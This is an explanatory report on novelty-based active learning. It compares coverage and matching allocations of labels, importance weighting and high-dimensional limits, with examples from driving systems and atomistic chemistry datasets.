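# Novelty-based active learning: choosing training examples to cover what a learner may meet

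## What novelty-based selection is

Novelty-based active learning is a method for choosing which examples people should label when a machine-learning system needs labelled training data and labels are expensive. It favours examples unlike those already labelled. The aim is for every input the system later receives to resemble something in its training data. The training set should therefore cover the range of possible inputs, but it need not match how often each kind occurs in use.

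A labelled example is an input together with the output the system should give for it, such as a camera frame from a car with every vehicle and hazard marked. An unlabelled example is the input alone. Camera frames cost almost nothing to collect because the cameras run all day, but a person has to mark them. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a radiologist needs about an hour to outline the brain tumours in one patient's scans, and gives the median rate for an American radiologist as $219 an hour. Labelling the scans of a thousand patients once would therefore cost more than $200,000. A project's label budget is the number of examples it can afford to label, and its pool is the set of unlabelled examples it chooses them from.

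Suppose the developers of a driving system have a pool of two million frames and money to label 1,000 of them. Nearly all the frames show dry motorway, and forty show a flooded road. In a real case involving floods, the driverless-taxi company Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 driving systems in May 2026. A few weeks earlier, one of its cars, with nobody inside, had detected water on a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road and carried on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week (IBTimes UK, *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*), so floods must be a very small part of what its cars meet, yet this one flooded road mattered far more than its share of the mileage. The recall report leaves the cause blank, and the car did detect the water, so there is no ground for blaming a shortage of flood pictures.

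### The loop

Active learning spends the budget in rounds. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, set out a procedure that, with the scoring rule left open, describes most of the field:

1. Score every example in the pool.
2. Select the *b* examples with the best scores.
3. Have a person label them.
4. Train a new model on all the labels gathered so far, and go back to step 1 until the budget runs out.

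Lewis and Gale used a batch size *b* of 4. Deep networks take too long to retrain after every four labels, so people who train them select larger batches. The first round needs some labels to start from, because an untrained network gives meaningless scores. Wang and colleagues note that most projects begin by labelling a random set.

A novelty score compares each candidate with the labelled examples. The simplest one is the distance to the nearest of them:

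novelty(x) = the smallest d(x, z) over all labelled examples z

Here d is a distance in feature space, the numerical representation the system uses to compare examples. A flood frame far from every labelled frame gets a high score. Once a person has labelled it, the next flood frame, which lies close by, gets a low score, so the loop has to recompute the scores in every round.

### Rare among the labels, or rare in the pool

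Many methods use density instead of distance to measure novelty. Density is how closely a set of examples clusters around a point in feature space, and an example is novel if it lies in a region of low density. However, density can be measured over different sets of examples, and the choice of set changes which examples count as novel.

Suppose a third of the frames in the pool come from night driving and, by accident, all the labelled frames come from daytime. A night frame is novel, since no labelled frame resembles it, but it is not rare. A frame of a flooded road is both novel and rare. If the developers then stage floods on a test track and label 500 frames of them, flooded roads are no longer novel, though they are still rare in the pool and in use.

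| | Common in the pool | Rare in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Few labels nearby** | Motorway at night | Flooded road |
| **Many labels nearby** | Motorway by day | Flooded road, after the test track |

Novelty depends only on the rows. The operating distribution, which is how likely the system is to meet different inputs in service, is separate and may include inputs that the pool lacks. For example, a pool recorded over a dry summer may contain no floods, in which case no rule for selecting from the pool can find one.

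The density of the labelled points is easy to confuse with the density of the whole pool. Pelleg and Moore's *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* examines a rule that selects the points to which a statistical model of the data assigns the lowest likelihood. The model is fitted to labelled and unlabelled points together, so a low likelihood mostly means that a point is unusual in the pool, although the paper likens the rule to choosing the points furthest from any labelled one. In its worked example, 2,000 points form an X and another 100 form a small circle, and an expert labels the 35 points with the lowest likelihood in each round. The first 35 all lie towards the tips of the X. The rule misses the circle, a category with no labels, because it is too compact for its points to seem unusual, and the second round misses it too.

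*Selective Sampling for Example-based Word Sense Disambiguation*, a paper about programs that work out which meaning of a word a writer intended, distinguishes density in the unlabelled pool from density among the labelled examples. An example is worth more if it has many unlabelled neighbours, because its label is informative about all of them, and worth less if it resembles an example already labelled. A rule that selects rare examples from the pool instead treats having many unlabelled neighbours as a reason against choosing an example. The right choice depends on whether the training set should match the inputs expected in use or cover the possible ones.

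Confusing rarity in the labelled set with rarity in the data as a whole sometimes does no harm. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) used a random tenth of Waymo's public driving data as the labelled set and the rest as the pool. It scored each detected object by its density in feature space, estimated from both parts together. Because the labelled set was a random sample, a vehicle that was rare in it was generally rare in the whole, so the choice of density can have made little difference. That choice could matter a great deal after several rounds of selection, or if the labelled data came from a different city.

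### Random sampling and uncertainty sampling

The obvious alternative is to pick at random. With forty floods among two million frames, a random 1,000 has about a 2% chance of including even one of them. Lewis and Gale had the same complaint about text: if one document in 1,000 is relevant and there are labels for 500, the sample will usually contain no relevant document at all. (The arithmetic gives about three times in five.)

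Lewis and Gale used uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples whose class the current model predicts with the least certainty. With two classes, those are the examples whose predicted probability is closest to one half. They tested the method on the titles of newswire stories, in ten categories that each made up less than half a percent of the collection. Starting from three positive examples, they reduced the number of labels needed for a given level of effectiveness by a factor of up to 500.

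Wang and colleagues list the usual ways to measure a model's uncertainty when there are more than two classes. *Least confidence* selects the example whose highest class probability, p₁, is lowest. *Margin* selects the one with the smallest gap between p₁ and the second-highest probability, p₂. *Entropy* selects the one with the largest −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is greatest when the model spreads its probability evenly across the classes. These measures can select different examples. If one frame has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for dry road, wet road and flood, and another has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, margin selects the first frame and the other two measures select the second.

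None of these formulas includes the positions of the labelled examples, and a model can assign a probability near 1 in a region where it has no labels. Such over-confidence is a well-known fault of deep networks. Dasgupta gives a small example of its effect in *Two faces of active learning*. The data lie along a line in four groups, and the learner has to find the best single cut between negatives on the left and positives on the right. The two end groups hold 90% of the data, so a small random starting set probably comes entirely from them. The first cut then falls in one of the two small middle groups, and since the most uncertain points are next to the cut, every later query falls there too. The learner never queries the other small group, which it classifies confidently and wrongly. Its error settles at 5% however many labels it gets, while the best cut would give 2.5%. A rule based on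 distance from the labelled points would eventually have queried the other small group.

Uncertainty sampling can miss the flood in the same way, because a network that has learned only "dry" and "wet" may well give "wet" a probability of 0.98 for a submerged road. Lewis and Gale avoided the problem by starting with three positive examples. They warned that without an initial classifier, a rare class might turn up only after a long period of random sampling. Pelleg and Moore found that on simulated data, choosing ambiguous points revealed new classes more slowly than choosing points at random. They explain that an ambiguous point is one that could belong to several known classes, and such a point seldom belongs to an unknown one.

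Uncertainty sampling can also waste labels on inputs that are merely hard. A distant car behind a lorry is difficult to detect however many such cars the training set contains. Jiang and colleagues distinguish hard inputs like this from rare ones, where the model does badly because it has seen too few examples. To measure how far different selection rules confuse the two, they used each rule to choose 1,268 tracks (a track is one object followed through time) and counted vehicles longer than seven metres as a stand-in for rare ones. Random selection gave 2.6% large vehicles. Selecting the objects on which five separately trained detectors disagreed most, a form of uncertainty sampling, gave 13.7%, and selecting for low density gave 30.6%. When they kept the disagreement rule but excluded objects that were far away or had few laser returns, the share rose to 24.6%, which closes about two thirds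 of the gap with low density. Size is only one way of being rare, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but a good part of what the detectors disagreed about was evidently hard rather than rare.

Novelty-based selection can waste labels on frames that look unusual but are easy to drive through, because the novelty score does not depend on whether the model already handles an input correctly.

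### Similar inputs, similar outputs

All of this rests on an assumption: inputs that are close together in feature space need similar outputs. For a numerical output, one way to write it is

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ K · d(x, z)

where f gives the correct output and K is a constant. If the nearest labelled example is at distance δ, then copying its label gives an answer that is off by at most Kδ. A training set that leaves no input far from a label therefore leaves no input with a large error, at least for a learner that behaves like this copying rule. The assumption is what makes a second label in the same place poor value, and it is also the reason to distrust the model a long way from any label. *Selective Sampling for Example-based Word Sense Disambiguation* builds it in directly, by assuming that each new label raises the certainty of its neighbours according to their similarity to it.

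Novelty-based selection can fail because inputs that look alike may need different outputs. If the pool fell into five neat clusters, each with a single class, five labels might be enough, but Dasgupta calls this "hopelessly optimistic" because there may be no neat clusters, and any that exist may not match the labels. On a road, a film of rain and half a metre of standing water can look nearly the same but require opposite behaviour. If the labelled set already has plenty of wet tarmac, the flood will get a low novelty score and go unlabelled. The reverse error is milder. A snowbound motorway and a desert one look very different, but if the correct output is the same for both, labelling the second adds little.

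### History

Statisticians were choosing evenly spread points well before machine learning used them. In an experiment, the "label" is the measured result, and a run can be at least as expensive as an hour of a radiologist's time. Kennard and Stone (1969), in *Computer Aided Design of Experiments*, described a sequential method for planning experiments under practical constraints that the standard designs ignored. They meant each step to cover the experimental region uniformly. The rule now named after them adds, at each step, the candidate whose nearest chosen neighbour is furthest away, which is the one with the highest score under the distance formula above. Random placement often covers a region poorly. The textbook chapter *Space-filling Design* notes that if ten points are placed at random in a square, two of them will probably fall close together, and that designs that fill the space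 reasonably well are rare, though a purely random design can be good in some cases.

Research on neural networks connected novelty with reliability. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop addressed a concern in industry that nobody could show a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use. Bishop identified inputs that differ significantly from the training data as an important source of error, proposed a numerical measure of novelty, and tested it on a network for monitoring oil flow through pipelines. In this report's terms, low density among the training inputs is a sign that the output may be wrong. Bishop used this sign to check a finished network, while active learning uses it to choose what to label next.

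In *Active Learning with Statistical Models*, Cohn, Ghahramani and Jordan list the rules of thumb then in use for choosing a query. The first, which they credit to Whitehead in 1991, is to go where there are no data. They preferred to choose the query that most reduces the expected variance of the learner's predictions, averaged over the known distribution of inputs. Their method therefore takes into account how common each kind of input is, which Whitehead's rule ignores.

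Sener and Savarese (2017) brought selection by geometry to deep learning in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, published at ICLR in 2018. Their method chooses whole batches of images by their positions in feature space. Practitioners have also used the name "diversity sampling", which Manning's *Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* defines as a search for items with combinations of features that are rare or unseen in the training data. This is novelty in the first of the two senses. More recent work extends the idea to categories that nobody has listed in advance. The method in *Deep Active Learning in the Open World* first selects a varied set of examples, then gives labelling priority to those that probably belong to an unknown class.

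## Deciding whether to cover the possible inputs or match the expected ones

Before selecting examples, developers have to decide whether the training set should match the inputs expected in use or cover the possible ones. Matching allocates labels in proportion to how often inputs occur in use, which makes the training set representative. Coverage spreads labels across the possible inputs regardless of how often they occur. A random sample of operating inputs achieves matching without any scoring, so novelty-based selection is worthwhile only where coverage does better.

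### Three kinds of road

Suppose a driving system is used on dry roads 90% of the time, wet roads 9% and flooded roads 1%, and its developers can afford 900 labels. Suppose also that after n labels from one kind of road, the system's error rate on that kind is 1/n, regardless of how many labels come from the other two.

Matching spends 810 labels on dry roads, 81 on wet ones and 9 on flooded ones. Equal allocation, the simplest form of coverage, spends 300 on each. The average error in use is the error in each region multiplied by the region's probability p, then summed:

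matching: 0.90/810 + 0.09/81 + 0.01/9 = 0.0033

equal allocation: 0.90/300 + 0.09/300 + 0.01/300 = 0.0033

Matching and equal allocation would give the same average error whatever the probabilities were. Under matching, a region with probability p gets 900p labels and contributes p/(900p), or 1/900, to the average, so the three regions together contribute 3/900. Under equal allocation, the error is 3/900 in every region, so the average is also 3/900.

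The average error is lowest when the number of labels in each region, n, is proportional to √p. One more label in a region lowers the average error by about p/n², and the minimum comes when this reduction is the same in every region. Under matching, an extra flood label lowers the error 90 times as much as an extra dry-road label, and under equal allocation the reverse is true. Making n proportional to √p gives 633, 200 and 67 labels and an average error of 0.0020, about 40% lower than under either of the other allocations.

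Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) derive the general form in *Shift is Good*. If error in a region falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of training examples from that region, the region's best share of the examples is proportional to p^(1/(1+α)), where p is the fraction of expected inputs that fall in it. This is √p when α is 1. Their example is a student with 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. If error in each subject falls as 1/n, with n now the hours of study, the student should give Chinese history 25 hours instead of 10, which cuts the expected error from 2.0% to 1.6%.

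All of this assumes that the operating distribution is known and fixed. Suppose the system moves, without being retrained, to a wetter region where 50% of roads are dry, 30% are wet and 20% are flooded.

| Allocation | Labels (dry, wet, flooded) | Average error, expected use | Average error after the shift | Error on flooded roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 810, 81, 9 | 0.0033 | 0.027 | 0.111 |
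| Square root | 633, 200, 67 | 0.0020 | 0.0053 | 0.015 |
| Equal | 300, 300, 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

Matching becomes eight times worse, while equal allocation does not change because its error is the same in every region. Equal allocation also has the best worst case. The highest average error that any operating distribution could produce is the error in the worst region, and with 900 labels no allocation can push that below 0.0033. Equal allocation therefore protects against distribution shift, but if use turns out as expected, the developers have accepted an average error of 0.0033 instead of 0.0020.

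Rare mistakes may also do more harm than common ones. If an error on a flooded road does 100 times the harm of an error elsewhere, the developers can multiply the flood probability by 100 and apply the square-root rule again, which now gives 380 labels to dry roads, 120 to wet and 400 to flooded. The severity of rare failures is therefore not in itself a reason to cover all inputs evenly, because developers who know the probabilities, harms and learning curves can calculate an allocation that will do better than a uniform one. Coverage is useful when developers don't know these quantities or doubt that they will stay the same.

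### How fast error falls

The tie between matching and equal allocation depends on the 1/n curve. If error falls only as 1/√n, the average error in expected use is 0.045 with matching and 0.058 with equal allocation. Raising the flood labels from 9 to 300 then cuts the flood error to about a sixth of its earlier value, compared with a thirty-third under the 1/n curve. In general, if error falls as 1/n^α, matching has the lower average when α is below 1 and equal allocation when α is above 1.

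The best rule for the 1/√n curve makes n proportional to p^(2/3). It allocates 711, 153 and 35 labels and gives an average error of 0.0427, against 0.0434 for the square-root rule, so a developer who assumes the wrong one of these two curves loses little. Equal allocation also still insures against a change in the inputs. After the shift to the wetter region, its average error stays at 0.058, while that of matching is 0.118.

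Facts that a system can only memorise are at the other extreme, because a second label for the same fact adds nothing. Medvedev and colleagues consider a long list of facts in which the k-th most common is used with frequency proportional to k^(−1.5). A matched sample wastes many labels on repeats, and its error falls as N^(−1/3) in the total number of labels N. With the best proportions, the error falls as N^(−1/2). To cut the error tenfold, a matched set must grow a thousandfold and the best set a hundredfold. Even the best set covers only the most common facts and leaves the rarest unlabelled, because labelling those would take labels from more common facts and raise the average error.

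These calculations assume that all regions have the same learning curve. Medvedev and colleagues show that when the curves differ, the regions with the slowest curves take an ever larger share of the budget as it grows. The calculations also assume that labels from one region teach the system nothing about another, but pictures of wet tarmac probably teach it something about floods. In a common model of such transfer, part of the error depends only on the total number of labels, so it is the same for every allocation and doesn't change the best shares.

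Medvedev and colleagues tested the idea on small language models of about 50 million parameters. The models had to apply chains of 10 to 50 "skills", each an arbitrary rule turning one digit into another. Some of the 100,000 skills were much more common than others. One model trained on chains like those in the test. For another, the researchers replaced 30% of this training data with single skills drawn evenly from the whole list. On chains of ten skills, the model trained on the mixture reached 6.5% error after 1.7 billion tokens (word fragments), while the other needed 4.1 billion. Some of the gain may come from the single-skill examples being easier to learn from, since the mixture changed the form of the examples as well as the frequencies of the skills.

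### Mismatched data can beat matched data

Training data from a different distribution than the test data can produce better results than matched data, even when nothing is known about the function to be learned. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015) showed this in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, contradicting the widespread assumption in machine learning that training data from the operating distribution are best. *Optimal Data Distributions in Machine Learning*, González's doctoral thesis (2015), gives the details. González tried each of 31 probability distributions on the interval from −1 to 1 as the source of the training data and as the source of the test data. For each pair, a learner faced 1,000 randomly generated classification problems, with 100 fresh training sets each.

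With the test distribution held fixed, training on mismatched data worked better than training on matched data in most runs for 14% of the pairs. For regression, where the output is a number, the figure was 21%, and it stayed near 20% when the training set grew from 500 to 3,000 examples. So a mismatched distribution picked without a reason usually does worse than a matched one.

One of González's worked examples compares something close to coverage with matching. The test inputs follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the learner does slightly better with training inputs spread evenly over nearly the whole interval than with training inputs from the same bell curve. The error is 1.0429 with the even spread and 1.0440 with the bell curve, in units of the noise variance. Noise that no learner could remove accounts for 1.0 of each error, so the even spread cuts the avoidable part by about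 2.5%.

In another example, with only five possible inputs and three training examples, González found a much larger gain, from 1.5778 to 1.1391. The best training distribution gives one of the five inputs a probability of zero. The best mismatched distribution may therefore be narrower than the operating distribution, so proof that mismatched data can outperform matched data doesn't show that broader data will.

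A better learning algorithm would not always remove the advantage of training on a distribution that differs from the test distribution. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that matching the two is not always optimal, even with the best learner for each training distribution that runs in a reasonable time. The result relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse).

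In the proof, the function to be learned contains a secret key. On almost every input of n bits, the output looks random to anyone without the key, but on n particular inputs the outputs reveal it. Training on those n inputs is therefore enough to learn the whole function. A random sample almost never contains them, since they are n out of 2ⁿ. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the construction is artificial and leaves open whether natural examples exist. The proof doesn't support coverage either. Its operating distribution is uniform over all inputs, so the training set that fails is spread evenly, while the one that succeeds covers only a tiny part of the input space.

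The kind of mismatch also matters in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026), a theoretical study of ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients). A sample from a shifted distribution can carry more information about the target task than an equally large sample from the target itself when the shift puts more weight on "high-frequency directions", the fine detail of the function. If the shift puts less weight on them, the learner needs far more of the shifted data before that data speeds up learning at all.

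### Correcting the proportions afterwards

Developers who have gathered the wrong proportions may not need new labels. Importance weighting, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, makes some training examples count for more than others. It applies to covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the inputs change in frequency but the correct output for each input stays the same. The weight on an example is

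w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

where the two densities are those of the operating inputs and of the training inputs. The learner then minimises the weighted average of its errors on the training set. In expectation, that average equals the ordinary average error in use, because multiplying by w cancels the training density and puts the operating density in its place.

If the developers labelled 300 frames of each kind of road, each dry frame gets a weight of 2.7, each wet frame 0.27 and each flooded frame 0.03. These unequal weights make the estimate noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted examples that would give an estimate about as stable. It is roughly N divided by the average of w², so the 900 labelled frames have an effective sample size of 367. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves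 the link between a large average w² and a small effective sample size.

Reweighting a matched set for the wetter region is harder. The effective sample size falls to 171, and each of the nine flooded frames gets a weight of 20, so one mislabelled flood has as much influence as 20 ordinary frames.

The method breaks down where the training density is near zero, and where the density is exactly zero the weight is undefined. Suppose floods make up one in 10,000 frames in the training distribution but a fifth of the frames in use. The correct weight for a flood frame is 2,000, but a set of 900 labels has about a 91% chance of containing no flood frames to weight. When the set does contain floods, there is usually only one such frame, and it carries nearly three quarters of the total weight. The estimate is therefore right on average over many possible training sets but badly wrong for almost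 any one of them.

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that theorists can control this noise when the ratio of densities has an upper limit. But *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes unlimited ratios as "quite common", and they can occur even with ordinary bell curves. If training and operating inputs follow bell curves with the same centre, and their standard deviations are 1 and 2 respectively, the weight is about 2 two units from the centre and about 200 at four units.

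A common remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the largest ones. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) presents the choice of power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and inflating the variance, with the best value depending on unknown features of the problem. Changing the weights does not supply labels for regions that have none.

Weighting examples is not equivalent to gathering better data, even when every region has plenty of labels. It would not reduce error in the three-road model, where the error on each road depends only on the number of labels from that road. Weighting helps when a model is too simple to fit every region well and must fit some less accurately to fit others better. A broad set therefore has one advantage over a matched set, because developers can later weight it towards expected use, though this adds some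 noise. Weighting cannot make up for regions missing from a matched set. Theories of reinforcement learning place similar requirements on the coverage of states and actions, called coverage conditions.

Developers can also combine the two approaches. If a fifth of the labels come from a random sample of operating inputs and the rest from a search for novel ones, the training density is at least a fifth of the operating density everywhere, so no weight can exceed 5. This limit holds only while the operating distribution remains the same as when they drew the sample.

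### What a random sample guarantees

The strongest case for matching the expected inputs concerns trust more than average error. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes it in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay on Arbital. His procedure runs while the system is in use. After the system handles each input, a random draw that it cannot predict determines whether a person will label that input and add it to the training data.

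Because any input might become a training example, nothing about an input can reveal whether it will. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee that there can be no noticeable difference between training and use. A statistical test could not tell the two sets of inputs apart, and a learner that behaves well on the training data must also behave well in use. The procedure handles gradual change, since labelling never stops, as well as spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data by accident and fail elsewhere. Christiano expects it to be overkill for most ordinary systems and is more interested in it as a model of what would work for very powerful ones.

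A set chosen for novelty offers no such guarantee. Its examples are unusual by design, so a capable learner could behave differently on ordinary inputs, and the labels would provide little information about those inputs. The average error on the set also doesn't estimate the average error in use, unless the developers know how likely each input was to be selected and correct for it.

But the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all inputs. If a system makes no mistakes on 900 random inputs, its developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.33%. Floods make up 1% of the inputs in the example, so a system that fails on a third of all floods and nothing else would have an error rate right at that limit.

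Christiano worked out how costly this can be in another essay, *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*. A system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and a person has time to answer only one of them. The day goes well if every prediction is acceptable and badly if even one is not. The measure of error is log loss, −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the person's actual answer. Christiano makes two assumptions about it:

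- Over any sequence of answers, the predictor's total loss is at most 10 bits higher than that of a predictor known to be good enough.
- If the predictor's expected loss for a day is within one bit of the good predictor's, all of that day's predictions are acceptable.

So on a bad day, the expected excess loss over the 100,000 questions is at least one bit. A question picked at random captures, on average, only a hundred-thousandth of that excess. Since the captured excess cannot total more than 10 bits, random labelling allows up to 10 × 100,000, or a million, bad days, which is about 2,700 years. An error confined to one question in 100,000 would spoil nearly two days in three, but such a question would be labelled only about once every 270 years.

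Christiano conjectures that no strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days. The figure comes from 2¹⁰ (1,024). In the worst case, there are about that many equally likely models of the person, each with one odd prediction of its own, and the learner can eliminate them only one at a time. If the conjecture is right, choosing questions well could save at most a factor of about a thousand.

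Christiano reaches the floor by choosing questions for disagreement rather than novelty. If the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses, and at least one in 1,000 by weight is good enough, then asking each day about the question on which they disagree most limits the bad days to 1,000. Two hypotheses may disagree about a question that looks entirely familiar. Christiano left the problem open for predictors whose workings are hidden, and suggested that it might be impossible without further assumptions. These are worst-case bounds that assume adversarial errors, so random labelling would often do far better than a million bad days. The gap still shows why matching alone is a poor way to find rare failures when one failure is enough to make a day bad.

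### The number of dimensions

Covering all possible inputs may require too many labels. If each input is described by ten numbers between 0 and 1, the possible inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube. Spacing points 0.1 apart takes about 10 along each side, or 10¹⁰ in all. Labeling them at one per second would take over 300 years. Each additional dimension multiplies the number of points by ten.

The previous section's bound, that copying the nearest label gives an error of at most Kδ, weakens the case for coverage when inputs have many dimensions. Halving the distance δ in d dimensions takes 2^d times as many labels, so the error bound falls only as n^(−1/d), or n^(−0.1) in ten dimensions. The more slowly error falls, the closer the best allocation is to matching. If error fell at the ten-dimensional rate on each kind of road in the three-road model, the best allocation would be 790, 97 and 13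 labels, close to matching's 810, 81 and 9. Over-sampling rare regions would then barely reduce average error, and the case for it would rest on distribution shift and the harm done by rare mistakes.

The standard reply is that real data occupy far fewer dimensions than their format allows. A camera frame has millions of pixel values, but most combinations are static, and the frames a car records vary in a limited number of ways. The relevant measure is the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which they vary.

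| Intrinsic dimension | Points needed at spacing 0.1 | Spacing that 1,000 points can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.50 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 0.71 |

Reducing millions of dimensions to three would make fine coverage practical, but reducing them to twenty would not. A project with 1,000 labels and ten intrinsic dimensions can cover about two positions along each dimension. That may be enough to include a dry road and a flooded one, but not to find the water depth at which a car should stop.

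Another weakness of the reply is that it counts only the directions in which existing data vary. A shift may move inputs in a new direction, and covering those inputs in advance adds back some of the dimensions that the reply removed. Developers who cover only plausible inputs have already moved partway from coverage towards matching, though they can still ignore how often each plausible input occurs.

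### Evidence from driving and chemistry

TTCov, a method from the chipmaker NVIDIA, shows what matching can gain when developers know where a system will operate. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Coverage*, start with unlabelled driving videos from the target setting. A model that handles both images and text describes each video, and the method breaks the description into short statements such as "The road is wet". The frequencies of these statements in the target videos form the distribution p*. The method then builds a training set from a large pool, adding at each step the clip that most reduces

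D(p* ‖ p̂) = Σ p*(L) log [p*(L) / p̂(L)]

where p̂ is the distribution of statements in the training set so far and the sum runs over all the statements L. The quantity, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. Despite the name of the method, the procedure is matching.

Chang and colleagues compared TTCov with Coreset, Sener and Savarese's geometric method, which covers the pool without regard to the target. When the target was Pittsburgh, 732 of the clips TTCov chose were close to a target clip in feature space, compared with 42 of Coreset's. Chang and colleagues present this as a measure of coverage, but those 732 clips could all be crowded around a few scenes. Measuring coverage requires counting the target clips that have a training clip nearby. On their separate coverage score, for a target that spanned several cities, the methods were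 much closer, with 0.80 for TTCov and 0.72 for Coreset.

The driving scores are a better test. Chang and colleagues trained a driving model on each selection and scored it in simulation on Navhard, a collection of difficult scenes. At a budget equal to that of an existing hand-picked training set, TTCov scored 24.42, Coreset 23.63 and random selection 20.15. At half the budget, Coreset scored 20.77 and TTCov 20.62. Scores from repeated training runs had standard deviations of roughly 0.4 to 1.8 points, so both gaps between TTCov and Coreset could be noise. The gap was large when the target was a single city. TTCov scored 20.23 to Coreset's 15.72 for Pittsburgh and, once the researchers had added Las Vegas, 38.11 to 29.69 there. Knowing the target seems to help when it is a small part of the pool. For a target as varied as the whole of Navhard, covering the pool did nearly as well without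 any knowledge of the target.

Chang and colleagues also tried giving rare statements extra weight using repeat-factor sampling. In its standard form, this technique multiplies the frequency f of anything rarer than a threshold t by √(t/f), so rare things end up with frequencies proportional to √f, as in the square-root rule. The strongest version matched the target less closely, with the divergence rising from 0.15 to 0.21, but it raised the driving score from 24.42 to 26.15, above the hand-picked set's 24.70. The mildest version lowered the score slightly, to 23.90, and some other departures from matching did serious damage, so the improvement came from this particular mismatch.

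Chang and colleagues acknowledge that TTCov cannot prepare a car for situations missing from both the target videos and a language model's general knowledge of driving. The opposite approach is to build a training set without expecting any particular inputs. Mazitov, Chorna and colleagues (2025) did this in *Massive Atomic Diversity* for models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Each label requires a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation. Most existing datasets consist of stable materials and structures close to them, because their makers were looking for useful materials. Simulations of melting or chemical reactions, however, pass through arrangements that are far from stable.

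The dataset has 95,595 structures. About a third are known crystals, and Mazitov and colleagues made many of the others by deliberately damaging crystals. They shifted atoms at random by distances of around a fifth of an atomic radius, swapped the elements for random ones from a list of 85, cut crystals along random planes and carved out clusters of two to eight atoms. Many of these structures could never exist in nature, but the researchers did limit how strange they could be by discarding those with extreme forces.

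Mazitov, Bigi and colleagues (2025), in *PET-MAD, a universal interatomic potential for advanced materials modeling*, trained a model on this set and compared it with others. One of these, Orb-v2, was trained on 32.1 million structures, over 300 times as many. The errors below are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom.

| Benchmark | Contents | PET-MAD | Orb-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPtrj | Inorganic crystals | 22.0 | 5.5 |
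| Alexandria | Inorganic crystals, including 1D and 2D ones | 52.2 | 11.6 |
| SPICE | Drug-like molecules and peptides | 3.7 | 70.8 |
| MD22 | Larger biological molecules | 1.9 | 142.9 |
| OC2020 | Molecules on catalytic surfaces | 17.6 | 20.6 |

Orb-v2 is about four times as accurate as PET-MAD on the inorganic crystals, the kind of structure it trained on, but PET-MAD is far ahead on molecules. Much of that lead must come from the ordinary molecules and molecular crystals in PET-MAD's training set, so it is better evidence for including many kinds of structure than for including unnatural ones. The catalytic surfaces are a fairer test of the unnatural structures, because the diversity set contains no molecules attached to surfaces. On these surfaces, PET-MAD is slightly better on energy and slightly worse on forces, a good result for so small a training set. The two models also differ in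 design and in the settings used to produce their labels, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

The diversity set also bears on the argument about dimensions. Mazitov, Chorna and colleagues described each structure by 1,024 numbers and found no small set of directions that accounted for most of the variation. Each added direction explained a little more, so they concluded that the intrinsic dimension is high. Their technique finds only straight directions, so it can overstate the dimension of data lying on a curved surface. Still, one would expect the reply about low dimensions to be weakest for a set built to include unnatural structures.

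The successor to this dataset covers small combinations of elements thoroughly instead of trying to cover every large structure. Malosso, Bigi and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality, high-information datasets for universal atomistic machine learning*, extended the set to 362,646 structures and 102 elements. They generated every pair of elements at ten distances. They had first picked trios of elements at random, but 2,306 random trios left most of the 182,104 possible combinations unsampled. They then went through the combinations systematically, and 92,278 of the resulting structures remained after calculation and cleaning. Pairs and trios are sensible to cover because forces between atoms depend heavily on near neighbours. Although the dataset was built for breadth, about a seventh of it serves one expected use, work on catalysts, for which they added 53,565 structures from chemical reactions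 on metal surfaces.

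## Measuring how novel an example is

A novelty score depends on which numbers developers choose to represent each example and how they turn those numbers into a distance or a density. Either choice can change which candidates they label first.

### Choosing a feature space

The developers of the driving system could represent a camera frame by its raw pixel values, the output of a network someone else trained on other images, the activations of a hidden layer in their own network, or the class probabilities their network predicts.

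Measuring distance between raw pixel values requires no model, but it gives every pixel the same weight. Two frames of a dry road taken half a second apart differ at thousands of pixels because the lane markings have moved, while a sheet of black ice may change very few. Raw distances also become nearly equal when there are many independent dimensions. If the 3,072 values in a small colour image each independently followed a bell curve, over 95% of the distances between pairs of images would be within 3% of the average. The candidate furthest from any labelled example would then be only slightly further away than the rest. The problem is milder for real images, which vary in far fewer ways.

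A pretrained embedding is the output of a network already trained on a large general collection. It is available before the project has any labels, and it tends to place images with similar contents close together if the network was trained on images of that kind. *Structural-Entropy-Based Sample Selection for Efficient and Effective Learning* (2024) rejects CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, for active learning because the unlabelled data may come from a domain that CLIP's training did not cover.

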